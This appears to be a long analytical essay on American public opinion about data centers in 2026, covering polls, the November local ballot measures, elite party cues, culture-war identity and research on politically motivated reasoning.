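Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. When pollsters include "neither support nor oppose," people without a firm opinion can choose it. The newest poll compared below, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* from mid-November 2026, showed that opposition had risen five points since July.

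| Poll | Where | Oppose | Support | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports, November 2026 | In your community | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | In your local area | 65% | 25–26% | 9–10% |
| CNBC, in Political Wire, October 2026 | Near your home | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | In your area | 61% | 14% | 25% |

Opposition is similar in all four polls, but support ranges from 13% to 35%. Support is lowest in the polls where many people gave an answer other than support or oppose. Most people who choose a middle answer seem to be those who would otherwise have weakly supported data centers. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen surveyed likely voters, Change Research surveyed registered voters and Annenberg surveyed adult citizens, and the polls took place months apart.

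Offering a neutral answer in a poll can also create a partisan gap. Suppose 60% of each party would oppose a local data center if they had to choose. If a third of the Republican opponents feel only mildly about it and pick the neutral answer when they can, Republican opposition falls to 40% and a 20-point gap appears, even though nobody has changed their mind. The parties in this example do differ in how strongly people object, but that difference is milder than the gap suggests.

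POLITICO's polling found much less opposition than the other polls. It put opposition at 28% in January, a month after Change Research found that 64% opposed data centers near their homes, and opinion cannot have changed that much in a month. POLITICO's figures are therefore more useful for following change over time than for judging how many people object. They also explain why only some reports say that most Republicans are opposed. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of Republicans were against local data centers, while in POLITICO's July poll only 33% of Trump voters were against one within three miles.

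Many respondents don't know much about data centers. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports for the Pew Research Center that views worsened between January and September but that many people remained unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. CBS News notes in the full title of *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) that few people "admit knowing a lot about them". Most people still had an opinion about whether data centers are good for the country. In an August poll, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) found that 51% considered new data centers bad for the country and 20% good.

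Trump proposed in October that developers pay communities a "dividend" and wrote that unpopular data centers had become popular after such deals. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports a poll that suggests otherwise and concludes that the proposal appears to have backfired.

### The local votes of November 2026

On November 3, voters in 39 jurisdictions across eight states decided 42 ballot questions on data centers, many of them binding (Miklian, 2026, *Data Center Constructions in the United States*). Unlike people answering a poll about a hypothetical data center, these voters were making actual decisions and could not give a neutral answer. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won every time, with 60.1% to 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%.

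Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, compared these results with the 2024 presidential vote. Of the 38 jurisdictions he could match, 29 had voted for Trump and nine for Harris. Two Ohio towns, Trenton and Granville, were almost 42 points apart in the presidential vote but less than three points apart on data centers. Trump won 77.0% of the two-party vote in Trenton, where 79.7% of voters backed the restrictive side in 2026. Harris won 64.7% in Granville, where 82.4% backed the restrictive side.

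Ballots are secret, but the minimum share of Trump voters who supported the restrictions can be estimated by assuming that Trenton's 2026 voters had the same political makeup as its 2024 voters. Even if every Harris voter, 23.0% of the total, chose restriction, the other 56.7 points of the 79.7% vote for restriction must have come from Trump voters. Trump voters made up 77.0% of the electorate, so at least 56.7 ÷ 77.0, or about 74%, of them voted for restriction. The same calculation for Granville gives at least 50%.

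Midterm and presidential turnout differ, so the assumption about the electorate's makeup is not exact, but only a large error would change the conclusion. Even if Trump voters had made up only 65% of Trenton's electorate in 2026, at least 69% of them would have voted for restriction.

These places are not typical of the country. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures in Trapnell's count. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) found in September that citizens' petitions had put 31 of that year's 38 known measures on the ballot, and petitions are easier to organize where many people are already angry. The results are strong evidence that Republicans will vote against data centers where there is an active campaign against them, but they don't show how Republicans would vote in a county that has never had a proposal.

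Press reports gave a slightly different count, 40 out of 41, which came from the election website Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the town voted 325 to 105 against new rules for large developments. The rules would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve a project.

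Miklian counts only questions specifically about data centers, and every result on his list was restrictive. He therefore cannot have included Harwood's measure, which covered large industrial projects of all kinds, and its absence explains why his list has no exceptions. Without Harwood, however, Ballotpedia's count would be 40 measures, not Miklian's 42. According to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a yes vote favored development on 13 of Ballotpedia's 41 measures and restriction on the other 28, or 27 without Harwood. Miklian also has 13 questions on which a yes vote favored development, but 29 on which it favored restriction, so he seems to have found two restrictive measures that Ballotpedia did not count.

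Tallies of local votes often disagree in this way because nobody officially collects them all. Maine, for example, does not report the results of local questions at state level (Redbud Consulting, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026), so anyone who wants them has to ask each town. Rogelberg's *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* (2026) reports that Redbud's own count reached 45 measures, again with Harwood as the only exception. All the counts support the same conclusion about opinion in these places.

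Even Harwood is weak evidence of enthusiasm for data centers. The measure would not have affected the center already under construction there. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed it partly because he thought the reviews would cost too much for such a small city, and he denied that the result was a referendum on data centers. Residents who proposed the measure said the campaign against it played a major part in its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

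### Opinion on AI itself

People's views of data centers don't closely follow their views of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition to local centers rose by 12 points, but the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years hardly changed, at 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer. Only 29% of people who used AI often expected a negative effect, compared with 54% of those who never used it. Yet the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 60% and 64%. A growing dislike of AI therefore cannot explain much of the rise in opposition to data centers.

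In the same survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, a majority of each party, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That 22-point gap is larger than the 15-point gap on local data centers.

Trump's supporters seem divided over the speed of AI development. In the CNBC poll, nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause, Political Wire reports. But only 29% of the same group would support a data center within 10 miles. Many of them appear to want the technology but not a data center nearby, which is also a common attitude to airports and power plants.

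Supporters of data centers often argue that the country needs them to compete with China. Annenberg found that people who expected AI to have a negative effect on US competition with China outnumbered those who expected a positive one by 38 percentage points. This result is ambiguous, because some of the pessimists may fear that China will get more out of AI, which could be a reason to build faster.

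Republicans and Democrats most clearly take opposite sides on whether to build more data centers across the country, which about half of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats support. The parties also differ on local construction and AI regulation, but on each issue both lean the same way. None of these questions measures affective polarization, since an opinion about a data center does not show what someone thinks of the other party's voters.

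Voters have nevertheless begun to associate the parties with different positions. In POLITICO's October poll, nearly half of Americans thought Republicans were more eager than Democrats to build data centers, up from 38% in January, and 44% thought Democrats would be the ones to stop a local project. These perceptions may affect votes, though they are not the same as trust in either party on AI. In the poll, 47% of respondents would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, but only 36% would be more likely to support a Republican who did. Support for a data center hurt candidates of both parties about equally, with 41% of respondents less likely to support a Republican who favored one and 39% less likely to support a Democrat who did. Less than two weeks before the election, 46% of Americans did not know where their own House candidate stood.

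## Cues from political leaders

An elite cue changes a person's mind only if the person hears and accepts it, so voters who don't know where a candidate stands can't follow that candidate's lead.

### How a cue changes an opinion

The political scientist John Zaller built an influential model of public opinion on those two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the chance that they receive it, multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have received it:

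P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, if received)

Attention to politics pushes the two chances in opposite directions. People who follow the news closely hear more messages, but they also know enough to recognize a message that clashes with their leanings, and to dismiss it. Suppose a Democratic leader comes out against data centers before anyone has formed a view. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

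| Attention to politics | Chance of hearing the message | Democrats who accept it if they hear it | Democrats persuaded | Republicans who accept it if they hear it | Republicans persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% | 60% | 12% |
| Middle | 60% | 80% | 48% | 40% | 24% |
| High | 90% | 80% | 72% | 10% | 9% |

The message opens a 63-point gap between the most attentive Democrats and Republicans, but only a 4-point gap between the least attentive. Among Republicans, it most often persuades the moderately attentive, who follow politics closely enough to hear it but not closely enough to reject it reliably. If the leaders of both parties had opposed data centers, attentive people in both parties would have accepted the message. On Zaller's account, the public divides by party when its leaders do, starting with those who pay the most attention.

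Data centers were long an obscure subject. E&E News' *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* describes a poll by Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned firm, in which most Americans had heard little or nothing about them. When asked about development in their own community, 36% were in favor, 32% were against and 32% were unsure. Politicians can easily change opinions this unsettled, provided people are paying attention to them.

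### Experiments with party labels

In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge a welfare program. The generous version paid a family with one child about $800 a month, plus extras such as food stamps, and the strict version paid $250. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the strict one. But when students read that their own party in Congress backed a program, they backed it too, and its content made no detectable difference. The students attributed their views to the details of the program rather than to their party.

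Cohen's programs were fictional, but Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could use real positions in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) because Donald Trump had at various times taken both sides of many issues. They surveyed about 1,300 people in early 2017 on ten policies, including the minimum wage. Some respondents read that Trump supported the liberal position, some that he supported the conservative one, and some read nothing about him. Republicans who read that he took the liberal side were roughly 15 percentage points more likely to take it themselves. Strong Republicans, admirers of Trump and people who knew little about politics followed him most.

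The least informed followed the cue readily, although in Zaller's model they are the hardest to reach. A survey experiment shows everyone the cue, so it measures acceptance but not reception. It therefore probably overstates how much a cue matters to people who would never have come across it.

In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock found that voters follow their parties less when they know more about a policy. He had people read news-style articles about changes to a state's health insurance for the poor, and varied both the policy and the parties' positions on it. The content of the policy affected opinions at least as much as the party positions did. This suggests that party cues should matter less to residents at a data center rezoning hearing, who may know the tax terms and the depth of the wells, than to a voter two states away who knows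 only that Trump is in favor.

A cue can also push people away from the position it signals, which Zaller's formula doesn't allow for. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage of climate change. They found that skepticism among Republicans grew in step with cues from politicians in the news, especially Democrats. A separate experiment with 3,000 people gave more direct evidence of cause and effect. Republicans seem to have inferred their own party's position partly from that of the Democrats.

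When Democrats attacked data centers in 2026, Republican support for them fell along with everyone else's. If data centers had followed the same pattern, the attacks would have increased Republican support.

### The poll question that named Trump

Trump's name seems to make Democrats less supportive of data centers, which is the clearest sign of a political cue in the dispute. A January 2026 POLITICO poll that Plautz and Marshall describe asked in two ways about building more data centers across the country. When the question didn't mention Trump, 61% of his voters, 49% of Kamala Harris's voters and 36% of people undecided about the midterms were in favor. When it described a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centers, support was 21 points lower among both Harris voters (28%) and the undecided (15%).

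Plautz and Marshall give no figure for Trump voters on the version of the question that named Trump, so their results don't show directly whether his supporters rallied. Support fell by 15 points among women and 12 among men, or by about 13 or 14 points overall. Since it fell by 21 points among Harris voters, it must on average have fallen by less than the overall figure among everyone else. Support among Trump voters may have fallen slightly, stayed the same or risen. In any of those cases, the partisan gap was wider when the question mentioned him.

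A worse problem is that the question's second version added Trump and AI together, so a Harris voter who turned against the plan could have been reacting to either. Barry Rabe, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, told Plautz and Marshall that both labels have negative associations, but that Trump's name seemed particularly damaging because support fell most among Democrats and the undecided. That inference is shaky, because Democrats are also more eager than Republicans to regulate AI.

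In Change Research's April survey, mentioning AI raised opposition to data centers nationally by only four points. If mentioning AI had a similarly small effect in January, mentioning Trump accounts for most of the 21-point drop. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have to randomly assign respondents to four versions of the question: one that mentions neither AI nor Trump, one that mentions only AI, one that mentions only Trump, and one that mentions both.

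*The Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences*, a study of candidates by Blatte, Piccoli and Zachem, did separate Trump's name from the policy attached to it. In October 2022, the researchers asked 1,346 adults about Terry Mitchell, a fictional Republican running for Congress. Half read that Mitchell held the usual Republican positions on taxes, health care and immigration, and half read that he held the opposite positions. Within each half, some read that Trump had endorsed him, some read that Trump would not, and some read nothing about Trump. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote for Mitchell, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

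Trump's endorsement lowered Mitchell's average rating among Democrats by 0.11 and raised it among Republicans by 0.05, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Policy mattered more to Republicans, whose rating of Mitchell rose by 0.16 when he held the usual Republican positions. But when he held the unorthodox positions, Trump's endorsement still raised his rating among Republicans by 0.11, and it lowered his rating among Democrats by 0.14, even though Democrats would normally like those positions.

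A cue from Trump can partly make up for a policy that Republicans dislike, and it can weaken the appeal of one that Democrats like. The study was too small to show whether the cue repels Democrats more than it attracts Republicans. It also measured willingness to vote for a candidate, which is different from an opinion about a data center.

### Did Republicans follow Trump in 2026?

At the start of the year it looked as though some of them had. In January, 55% of Trump voters who called themselves MAGA Republicans supported a new data center in their area, according to Politico's *Data centers are a growing political issue* (2026). Among Trump's other voters the share was 38%, barely above the 36% of Harris voters. Nearly all of the difference between the two electorates therefore came from Trump's most devoted supporters, the people most likely to take a cue from him. (They may also differ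 from other Republicans in ways that have nothing to do with cues.)

Trump kept promoting data centers as public opinion turned against them. At the White House on August 19, he said that if he were a mayor or governor who had the chance to get a data center, "I would absolutely want it because the jobs are enormous" (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026, *Trump continues to tout data centers, even as they become toxic*). On August 31 he went further, writing on Truth Social that people who spoke out against the projects must want to "end up being backwards and poor" (Herrington, 2026, *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up ‘Backwards*). If Republicans follow Trump on this issue, their support for data centers should have recovered after these statements.

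Support had been falling before he spoke. Between January and July, the share of Trump voters who would support a data center within three miles dropped from 45% to 34% in the POLITICO series, BTW Media reports. In mid-August, the polling firm Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap and found 75% opposed to a data center near their community, according to TechRadar (2026). Among Republicans, opposition exceeded support by 43 percentage points, Common Dreams reports.

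MAGA supporters' backing for local data centers showed no sign of recovering in the autumn. In the October CNBC poll that Political Wire quotes, 29% of them supported a nearby data center, a little more than half the share that had favored one in January. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the exact size of the drop means little.

Two pollsters each asked the same question before and after the August 31 post, though the results cover the whole public. Opposition to a local data center rose from 52% in late June, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* (2026), to 57% in mid-November. In the POLITICO poll, it rose from 41% in July to 50% in October. Republicans could have moved toward Trump while others moved away, but a big shift is unlikely. If Republicans were a third of POLITICO's sample and their opposition had fallen by 10 points, everyone else's would have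 had to rise by more than 18 points in three months.

This evidence does not rule out that Trump's words had an effect. There is no control group, and Republican opinion might have fallen further if he had kept quiet. Hostile advertisements were running in the same weeks. He was also probably posting because data centers were facing opposition, which would make his posts look ineffective even if they helped. Some Republicans never saw the posts, and those who did are unlikely to have learned anything new, because he had been promoting data centers on social media since at least January.

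### Politicians who broke with their side

Republican voters also heard from other Republican leaders. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, became a vocal critic of data centers and proposed an AI "bill of rights", which failed. He also opposed Trump's attempts to override state AI laws, POLITICO reported in May. Dean Ball, who led the writing of Trump's AI plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott promised tougher treatment of the industry while facing attacks from his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa. Trump called Abbott's promise "a mistake", and Abbott's office replied that "Texans must come first", Bedayn and colleagues report.

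By July, at least 12 Republican candidates for Congress or governor had run advertisements against data centers, nearly half of all the candidates who had done so since December. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Candidates Break With Trump as Polls Flash Warning* (2026) cites this count from Bloomberg News. By late October, Democrats accounted for almost 80% of such advertisements in the closest races, according to POLITICO.

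In one of the Republican advertisements, Chuck Gray, a candidate for Wyoming's only House seat, promised to stop data centers and told Silicon Valley to build its "liberal empire" somewhere else. Gray was attacking the same technology industry that left-wing critics call an oligarchy, but he linked it to Democrats. This let him oppose data centers without sounding like a Democrat. Republicans who hear his message learn that opposing data centers is conservative, regardless of Trump's position.

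Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted a nationwide pause on data center construction. In the Democratic primary for Michigan's Senate seat, Abdul El-Sayed set out "terms of engagement" that would stop companies from passing their energy costs to other customers. His rival Mallory McMorrow opposed projects that raise household rates or hurt the water supply, but told voters that "done right, data centers are a transformational opportunity". Haley Stevens, the centrist in the race, spoke of a clear policy framework and union jobs. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania welcomed Amazon's promise to spend more than $20 billion in his state but later turned to restrictions, a change The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called a major shift.

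Several politicians ended up far from where they had started:

| Politician | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Abbott, Republican governor of Texas | Celebrated a $40 billion Google investment in November 2025 | By August 2026, promised to end a sales tax exemption and hold up projects to review their energy use |
| Tom Tiffany, Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin | Called data centers "exciting new technology" in January 2026 | By July, appeared in an advertisement beside a cow, promising to protect farmland from "big data" |
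| Josh Shapiro, Democratic governor of Pennsylvania | Proposed safeguards for electricity customers and resources in February 2026 | Announced plans to restrict development in August |
| David Crowley, Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin | Said the state could become an AI and data hub for "the entire globe" | By August 2026, called for stricter regulation and a local veto over projects |

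All four, two from each party, moved toward restriction. Cues this similar give voters little reason to divide by party. Trump is the main exception, though he softened his position in October, when he suggested that developers pay communities a "dividend".

### Do leaders follow voters?

The politicians in the table may also have been following voters' opinions instead of shaping them, which is an objection to the idea of cues. Shapiro said his position evolved as he listened to people in places like Archbald, a small town with six data center campuses under construction. In an August memo about Sherrod Brown's attacks on Senator Jon Husted in Ohio, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee wrote, "Brown is using it because it works." In September, Trump's pollster advised Republican candidates to stress the conditions they would put on development, according to Isenstadt (2026), in *Scoop*.

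They had good reason to listen. In the January poll, 20% of Democrats said they would be less likely to back a Democratic candidate who supported a data center, while only 7% said the same of one who opposed it.

Gabriel Lenz made the best-known case for the opposite view in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). He used panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, to test whether voters chose a candidate for a policy or adopted the policy because they liked the candidate. When a campaign made an issue prominent, he found little evidence that people switched to the candidate who agreed with them. More often, they kept their candidate and changed their opinion to match the candidate's.

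David Broockman and Daniel Butler found a similar effect outside survey experiments. In their study, *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), state legislators sent constituents letters stating their positions on policy. Constituents often adopted their legislator's position, even when the letter gave hardly any argument for it.

Critics reply that Lenz's conclusion holds mainly for opinions people don't care much about. Michael Tesler (2015) argued that voters adopt a leader's view on unsettled questions, but that long-held attitudes, such as those rooted in race or religion, shape their choice of leader. Paul Goren and Christopher Chapp (2017) found that views on abortion and gay rights could change which party people identified with.

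At the start of 2026, most Americans had no settled opinion on data centers. The Michigan Republican strategist Jason Roe told Politico that only people dealing with a data center in their own community were worked up about the issue. In the January poll, 30% of people living within a mile of a data center expected the issue to matter in November's elections, compared with 17% of all Americans.

In the same poll, however, 53% of people living within a mile of a data center would support another, compared with 31% of those living 20 miles or more away, so living beside one doesn't necessarily turn people against it. Plautz and Marshall suggest that city dwellers have got used to the buildings, while people in less populated areas are seeing them for the first time. If so, the voters who frightened the politicians were mostly facing their first proposal and feared effects that had not yet happened.

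Jeremy Merrill of the Washington Post analyzed politicians' newsletters and social media posts about data centers. According to FlowingData's summary, Democrats had been negative since 2025, and Republicans, who had stressed the benefits, turned negative at the beginning of 2026. That January, though, 45% of Trump voters would still have supported a nearby center and 26% would have opposed one. Many Republican politicians therefore changed their tone before most of their voters objected, but this doesn't settle who led. The politicians may have led those voters, or they may have seen the protests at county hearings and expected more voters to object.

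The fall in Republican support is weaker evidence against the influence of leaders' cues than it first appears, because Republicans who ignored Trump may have been following their governor.

Influence probably ran in both directions. Residents facing a proposal likely objected first, politicians noticed, and their speeches and advertisements then reached people who had never thought about data centers. Lenz's account would mostly fit those distant voters but not the residents.

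### A model in which leaders gain from a divided public

Leaders might also want the public to be divided. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) explores that possibility with a mathematical model, prompted by the prospect that AI will make persuasion cheap. It contains no data on real politicians.

In each period of the model, a ruling elite wants one of two policies and needs at least half the public to support that policy. If circumstances change, the elite may want the other policy in the next period. It can shift public opinion, but large shifts take disproportionately more effort than small ones.

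Suppose that an elite must spend *x*² units to move public opinion by *x* percentage points and that getting the policy it wants is worth 900 units. Today 80% of the public supports the current policy, which the elite also wants, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the other policy in the next period. If it leaves opinion alone and then needs to switch, it must lower support by 30 points, to 50%, which takes 900 units and wipes out the gain. If it lowers support to 70% now, it spends 100 units today, but a later switch takes only 400 and leaves a gain of 500. An even chance of 500 is worth 250, so the elite comes out 150 ahead. It therefore has a reason to weaken support for a policy it currently wants, because doing so makes a later switch easier.

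Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this position never moves opinion away from an even split, and that cheaper persuasion brings the split sooner. The elite's best choice can change if a rival will take power next and always wants the opposite. Suppose the rival will pay up to 900 to get its way, enough to move opinion by 30 points. It can profitably overturn a 70% majority but would gain nothing by overturning an 80% one, so the first elite now does better to leave the public united. When Kunievsky simulated a long contest between two elites, costly persuasion could keep the public cohesive, while very cheap persuasion pulled opinion back toward an even split because neither side could stop the other from overturning the majority.

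The assumptions fit the data center dispute badly. They are that only the elite in power can move opinion, that this elite knows exactly what a shift will cost, and that voters never learn about a policy for themselves. Trump was in power throughout 2026, yet opinion moved steadily against him.

In the model, polarization also means closeness to an even split, which differs from a partisan gap. In the POLITICO series, supporters fell from 57% of the people who took a side on a nearby data center in January to 37% in July, which is further from an even split. Polarization therefore fell slightly by the model's measure, while the gap in opposition between Harris and Trump voters nearly tripled.

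## When a technology becomes a badge of group identity

A voter who has copied a governor's view of data centers can drop it when the governor changes course, but that gets harder once the voter's friends treat the view as a sign of belonging. Issues that become signs of belonging are often called culture-war issues, and they differ from ordinary policy disputes in three ways. First, a position signals who someone is. For example, a stranger who knows a person's opinion on gun control can guess how that person votes and perhaps how often they go to church. Second, compromise looks like betrayal. Third, people judge evidence by who supplied it, sometimes before they look at its content.

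By that standard, St. Joseph County had an ordinary dispute when it approved Amazon's campus in 2024, because council members who disagreed about the tax discount could have settled on a smaller one.

### Culture wars and lined-up identities

The sociologist James Davison Hunter popularized the term "culture war." His book *Culture Wars* (1991) described conservative Catholics, Orthodox Jews and fundamentalist Protestants joining forces against progressives. Pew Research Center (2006) summarized his account as a conflict between traditionalists, who hold to an inherited morality, and progressivists, who prize openness to change. "Culture Wars, Shooting Wars," a First Things review of a later Hunter book, explains that such conflicts are hard to settle because moral positions, "when seriously held, do not admit of compromise."

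In a 2006 debate published as Pew Research Center's *Is There A Culture War?*, Hunter argued that leaders and activists carry on the culture war, and he put the committed core at 5% to 7% of the population on each side. Ordinary people join when something happens close to home, and they find "scripts that are already pretty well worked out". A rezoning hearing could work this way, if residents who came to talk about wells found ready-made stories about oligarchs and China.

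If Hunter is right, polls showing majority opposition to data centers in both parties don't rule out a culture war among the people who run campaigns. But leaders haven't divided cleanly by party either, since governors of both parties moved toward restriction in 2026.

Alan Wolfe, a political scientist who debated Hunter, replied that almost every person is divided internally between tradition and freedom, rather than belonging to one of two camps. He added that groups change sides. By his account, the Southern Baptist Convention endorsed the Supreme Court's 1973 decision legalizing abortion and repudiated that support ten years later. An issue not yet firmly tied to a party can therefore become so within a decade.

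The political scientist Lilliana Mason, who has studied what makes party labels so powerful, describes party identity aligning with race, religion, culture and geography in Salon's *Scholar Lilliana Mason* (2018). When these identities overlap only loosely, people have what New America (2018), reviewing Mason's book *Uncivil Agreement*, calls "a wonderful mess of things to agree and disagree about." When they align, losing an election also feels like a defeat for one's church and hometown.

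Mason (2015) argues in *I Disrespectfully Agree* that this alignment has increased partisan bias, activism and anger, and that these can grow more than disagreement about policy does. Scientific American reports that in two later surveys, calling oneself liberal or conservative explained only a small part of people's positions on six issues, including abortion and gun control.

Mason's work suggests that hostility between the parties already exists, so a data center dispute doesn't have to create it. A party label could bring that hostility into a dispute even when most people agree on the issue. Many of these disputes now divide people of the same party and unite people from opposing parties, which should limit partisan anger as long as that pattern continues.

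### Why people might protect a belief

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the best-known theory of how group loyalty affects judgments of fact. He calls the process identity-protective cognition. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, set out the reasoning, which has five main premises:

1. People depend on their groups for trust, support and sometimes work, so they have a stake in staying in good standing.
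2. Occasionally, opposing answers to a factual question become symbols of loyalty to opposing groups.
3. Getting such a question wrong costs an individual almost nothing, because one person's belief cannot change national policy or the size of a risk.
4. Disagreeing with the group can cost a great deal, from lost trust to lost business.
5. People therefore tend to interpret evidence so that it supports their group's answer, and those who are best at reasoning have the most skill to do it with.

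On this theory, adopting the beliefs of one's group is sensible for each person but harmful collectively, because the public fails to agree on facts that would protect it. Kahan and colleagues stress that factual questions rarely become badges of group identity. Americans do not divide into camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

The third premise is weaker for a data center across the road. Suppose a mistaken belief leads someone to vote for a policy that would cost them $10,000. If one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a national election, the mistake costs a tenth of a cent on average. In a town vote with about 430 voters, as in Harwood, North Dakota, the chance could be as high as 4% if everyone else were equally likely to vote either way, and the same mistake would cost about $400 on average. Few local votes are that close, and Harwood's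 was not, but residents still have far more reason than distant voters to get the facts right. If Kahan is right, identity should distort opinions about building data centers nationally more than opinions about a particular site.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

In 2013, Kahan and colleagues tested the theory on a nationally diverse sample of 1,111 US adults. They gave each person the results of one invented study and asked what the results showed. In one version, the study concerned a new skin cream:

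| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 25% got worse, compared with 16% of those who did not. Readers may miss this and conclude that the cream works because the largest number is in the first box. In another version, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the cream did help. Two more versions used the same numbers to show how many cities had rising or falling crime, depending on whether they had banned carrying concealed handguns.

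Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, people who scored well on a separate test of numeracy (skill with numbers) were more often right, and politics made no meaningful difference. On the gun ban problem, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. Even numerate people tended to accept the tempting wrong answer if it suited their politics, but they were more likely to look again and find the mistake if it didn't.

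Among people who got seven of the nine numeracy questions right, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were an estimated 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among people who got three right, the estimated gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps is the evidence that skill with numbers makes partisans more biased, but it has a margin of error of 16 points and comes from a single political issue.

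Other researchers have mostly failed to find that difference. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters had blamed the failures on small, unrepresentative samples, and a 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project disputed one of the failures in detail.

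To address the objection about samples, Stagnaro and colleagues used a probability sample of 2,355 Americans, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. They covered five political topics using the original numbers. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the less numerate half showed the larger bias, although this difference could have been due to chance.

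Studies don't always find the basic bias, either. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar problems about pandemic topics such as masks and lockdowns, and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans. Kahan's claim that group identity can bias judgment is therefore better supported than the claim that it biases clever people most.

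### Loyalty or prior belief?

Partisans may also read the same study differently because they start with different beliefs. Someone who has seen ten studies find that a policy works has good reason to check the arithmetic in an eleventh that finds the opposite. If Democrats and Republicans have read different studies, this ordinary caution will look like party loyalty.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that the usual experiments often cannot separate the effects of political motivation from those of prior beliefs. Reversing a study's conclusion makes it less welcome to one party, but may also make it less plausible to that party's members. The same researchers therefore accounted for prior beliefs in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), and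 found that group identity still affected reasoning. Cognitive sophistication strengthened the effect of prior beliefs, but the researchers found no evidence that it strengthened the effect of identity.

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, created identities with no history by randomly assigning 1,411 US adults to groups across two experiments. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, a fake personality test placed people on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged statements, such as one that Spain had produced more Nobel laureates than Greece, and they accepted flattering claims about their own team more readily. Because assignment was random, the teams had equal prior knowledge, so differences in knowledge cannot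 explain the result. The stakes were trivial, however, and the study doesn't show how much of the bias in real politics comes from loyalty.

The same uncertainty affects arguments about electricity prices. A New Jersey Democrat who dismisses the finding by Watten and colleagues that data centers lowered household prices may be protecting a group identity, or may have read about the recent price rises in PJM and reasonably doubt that the finding still applies.

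### "Woke AI", doomers, Luddites and oligarchs

The charge that AI is "woke", or slanted toward progressive social views, follows party lines. Trump has made it often, and his July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites several studies finding that language models lean left when they discuss American politics. On the left, Democratic Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez warned in 2019 that machines automate human bias, and organizers have promoted a "QuitGPT" boycott as political donations from AI companies and their executives have grown.

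Ordinary voters were less divided before the order. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey of 1,756 Americans on what mattered to them when choosing an AI service. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated efforts to reduce bias 5.5 on average, not far below accuracy at 6.0. Democrats gave these efforts more weight than other Americans did, but the gap was smaller than the one between Green Party supporters and other voters in Germany.

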